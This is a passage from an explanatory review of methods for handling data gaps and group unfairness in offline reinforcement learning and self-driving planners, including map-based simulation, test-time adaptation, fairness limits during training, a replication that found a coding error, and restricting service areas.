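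The simulation leaves out much of what makes driving difficult. As in the transfer tests described earlier, the policy never has to interpret a camera image, and it controls every moving vehicle, so the other drivers may be unusually predictable. Each car also moves exactly as the policy commands. A map can't show how assertively people merge or when they give way. Wang and colleagues also found situations their maps covered poorly, such as kerbside parking and unmapped access areas. They present NOMAD as a cheap way to adapt a policy and don't claim the adapted policy is ready for real streets.

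Relying on maps could also preserve a gap between districts. The town's map lists 4 minutes for South's side street, so a simulator built from it would teach a planner to take that street. When a district supplies few trips, a company also has fewer chances to discover mistakes like the one about the gated road in Nottingham, so the district's map may be worse.

### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without being given the correct answers. The method from Fang and colleagues, which lowered collision rates in the three Singapore districts, uses two signals: the model's confidence about what its cameras show, and the distance between the car's actual position and the position the model predicted a moment earlier. After each camera frame, the method makes a small update to improve both. It limits how much the update can change the model and cancels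 the update if the position error doesn't fall.

The method is fast, taking about 20 milliseconds per frame on average. It changes about 0.01% of the model's parameters. (The paper's text gives 0.11%, but its own parameter counts work out to a tenth of that.)

The main tests added heavy noise to the camera images. For a planner called UniAD, the average distance from the human driver's path was 0.94 metres with clean images, 1.38 metres with noise, and 1.25 metres with noise and adaptation. Adaptation therefore removed about 30% of the error that the noise added. Across six models, it recovered an average of 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed an average of 30% of the increase in collisions. On NAVSIM, where the method could make only one update per scene, it recovered 9% of the lost score.

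Tests with fog, snow and changes in brightness gave similarly partial results. These conditions change how a familiar street looks, while a new city can also have different road layouts and traffic rules. The Singapore test is closer to the problem of missing places, but it covers only one model moved from one city to another.

The position signal may also work better in these tests than it would in a driverless car. A human was driving when the nuScenes data were recorded, so the signal reflects what a competent local driver did a moment earlier. In a driverless car, the signal would come from the car's own movements. If the car followed a bad plan closely, its position would match the prediction and the signal would show no error. Fang and colleagues report one simulated case in which the model controlled the car and adaptation prevented a sideswipe, but that isn't enough to establish how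 often this would happen.

### Limiting the gap directly

Developers can make a small gap part of the training goal instead of changing the data. The method from Guo and colleagues maximizes average reward while keeping the gap between two groups below a limit. When the gap exceeds the limit, training gives more weight to the worse-off group's rewards and less to the other group's. It reduces this adjustment once the gap is within the limit.

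The table shows the effect on the biased logs described earlier, where the reward is the share of people who get the correct answer.

| Data and groups | Limit on the gap | Gap: without limit → with limit | Average reward: without limit → with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 0.03 | 0.072 → 0.009 | 0.501 → 0.492 |
| Drug use, by gender | 0.03 | 0.094 → 0.009 | 0.463 → 0.491 |
| Income, by gender | 0.07 | 0.172 → 0.064 | 0.787 → 0.776 |
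| Income, by race | 0.05 | 0.092 → 0.054 | 0.797 → 0.802 |
| Exam grades, by parents' education | 0.07 | 0.158 → 0.035 | 0.672 → 0.624 |

The largest drop in average reward was about 5 percentage points, for exam grades. Guo and colleagues ran 15 such comparisons of training with and without the limit, including some on other types of log. The limit narrowed the gap in all 15, while average reward fell in six and rose in eight. A limit can't improve on the best possible policy, so those increases must come from chance or from imperfect training without the limit. The average gap still exceeded the limit in six of the 15 comparisons.

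Guo and colleagues warn that a strict limit can cause levelling down. If the weight on the better-off group becomes negative, training pushes that group's results down. A small gap can also come with poor service under an earlier method, RobinHood, which is designed to guarantee with high probability that the gap stays within the limit. On the drug-use data, RobinHood usually achieved a small gap, but its answers were correct only 12 to 20% of the time, compared with about 25% for picking one of the four answers at random.

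The cases above all involve single decisions. For sequences of decisions, Chi and colleagues build on their finding that groups can have different returns because they visit different states. Their method converts each group's states into an internal representation and trains the two groups' representations to be similar. Each alignment step changes only the representation of the group with the higher return, to avoid hurting the other group.

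The tests used simulated users of film and book recommendation services, with 32 recommendations per user. More frequent alignment narrowed the gap between men and women or between age groups, but it also lowered the total return in all three tests. The paper plots these losses without giving numbers, so it is hard to judge whether the narrower gap was worth the lower return.

Alignment suits groups that need similar decisions in similar states. It could do harm in the town, because training the planner to represent South's side street and North's alike would remove the information it needs to tell them apart and give South better advice.

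A fairness goal also can't make up for missing data, as theorists have shown for pessimistic methods. *[Re] FairDICE*, a replication by Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), provides a practical example. It re-examined an offline reinforcement learning method that balances several goals, such as the interests of different groups. The original study had reported strong and stable results on simulated robots. The replication found that a coding error had cancelled the method's fairness weights in those tests, so the method had only copied the recorded behaviour. The original researchers confirmed the error.

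After Adema and colleagues fixed the code, the results depended heavily on a setting that controls how far the policy may depart from the data. Most values of this setting produced worse policies than plain copying. Developers would normally try several values and keep the best, but offline learning is meant for situations where such trials are too risky or expensive.

The replication also tested skewed data from a small maze with three goals, where 80% of the recorded visits were to one goal and 10% to each of the others. Jain's fairness index is 1 when all goals receive equal returns, and a policy that kept the 80/10/10 split would score 0.51. The corrected method scored 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when it learned from balanced data. In another test, with 100 simulated people in five groups, it came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions but failed with biased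 ones.

### Keeping the policy out of places it doesn't know

The simplest way to prevent a policy from making bad decisions in a place is not to use it there. Wang and colleagues note that driverless cars work reliably on only a small fraction of the world's roads and that companies mostly expand city by city. An operator can also decide street by street where to use the policy. In the NAVSIM results, the benefit of earlier training drives disappeared more than 5 metres from their routes, which suggests that deciding at this finer scale could matter.

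Whether switching a policy off for a group helps them depends on what they would do without it. If the town's operator switched off the planner with the single slowness factor in South, people there would go back to choosing their own roads. Since 96% of them would take the main road, their average trip would fall from 8 minutes to 6.08. Correct advice would save them only another 5 seconds on average.

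If the shortcut in South were as good as the one in North, people without the planner would average 5.92 minutes when they could have had 4. Going without a driverless taxi service may leave people even worse off, because somebody who can't drive and has no bus nearby lacks an alternative like the main road. No known study has compared the harm of bad service with the harm of no service in routing or driving.

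Restricting the service area can also hide the inequality it creates, because leaving out a district can raise the average return and even the worst-group return. An audit would have to count the people who wanted the service and couldn't get it. The operator also gets no data from the excluded district that could help it extend service there, unless it sends human drivers to record the streets. Publishing a plan to do so, with a date, would make it easier to tell a temporary restriction from permanent neglect.

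### What each remedy needs

A district with few recorded trips may also have an inaccurate map and no record of which groups its users belong to, so some remedies will be unavailable there.

| Remedy | Data from the place or group | Map | Group or district labels | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting more data | New records | No | Yes, to decide where to collect | No |
| Importance weighting or group DRO | Some existing records | No | Yes, in the standard versions | No |
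| A model for each region | Enough records for a steady estimate | Only to store local information | District | No |
| NOMAD | No recorded driving, but speed limits and rough traffic density | Yes, with individual lanes | No | Yes |
| Test-time adaptation | Camera images and positions from the current drive | No | No | No |
| Limit on the gap, from a fixed log | Past decisions and results for each group | No | Yes | No |
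| Aligning the states that groups visit | Repeated interactions with each group | No | Yes | Yes, or trials with real users |
| Restricting the area of use | A record of which streets the data cover | Yes, to set the boundary | No | No |
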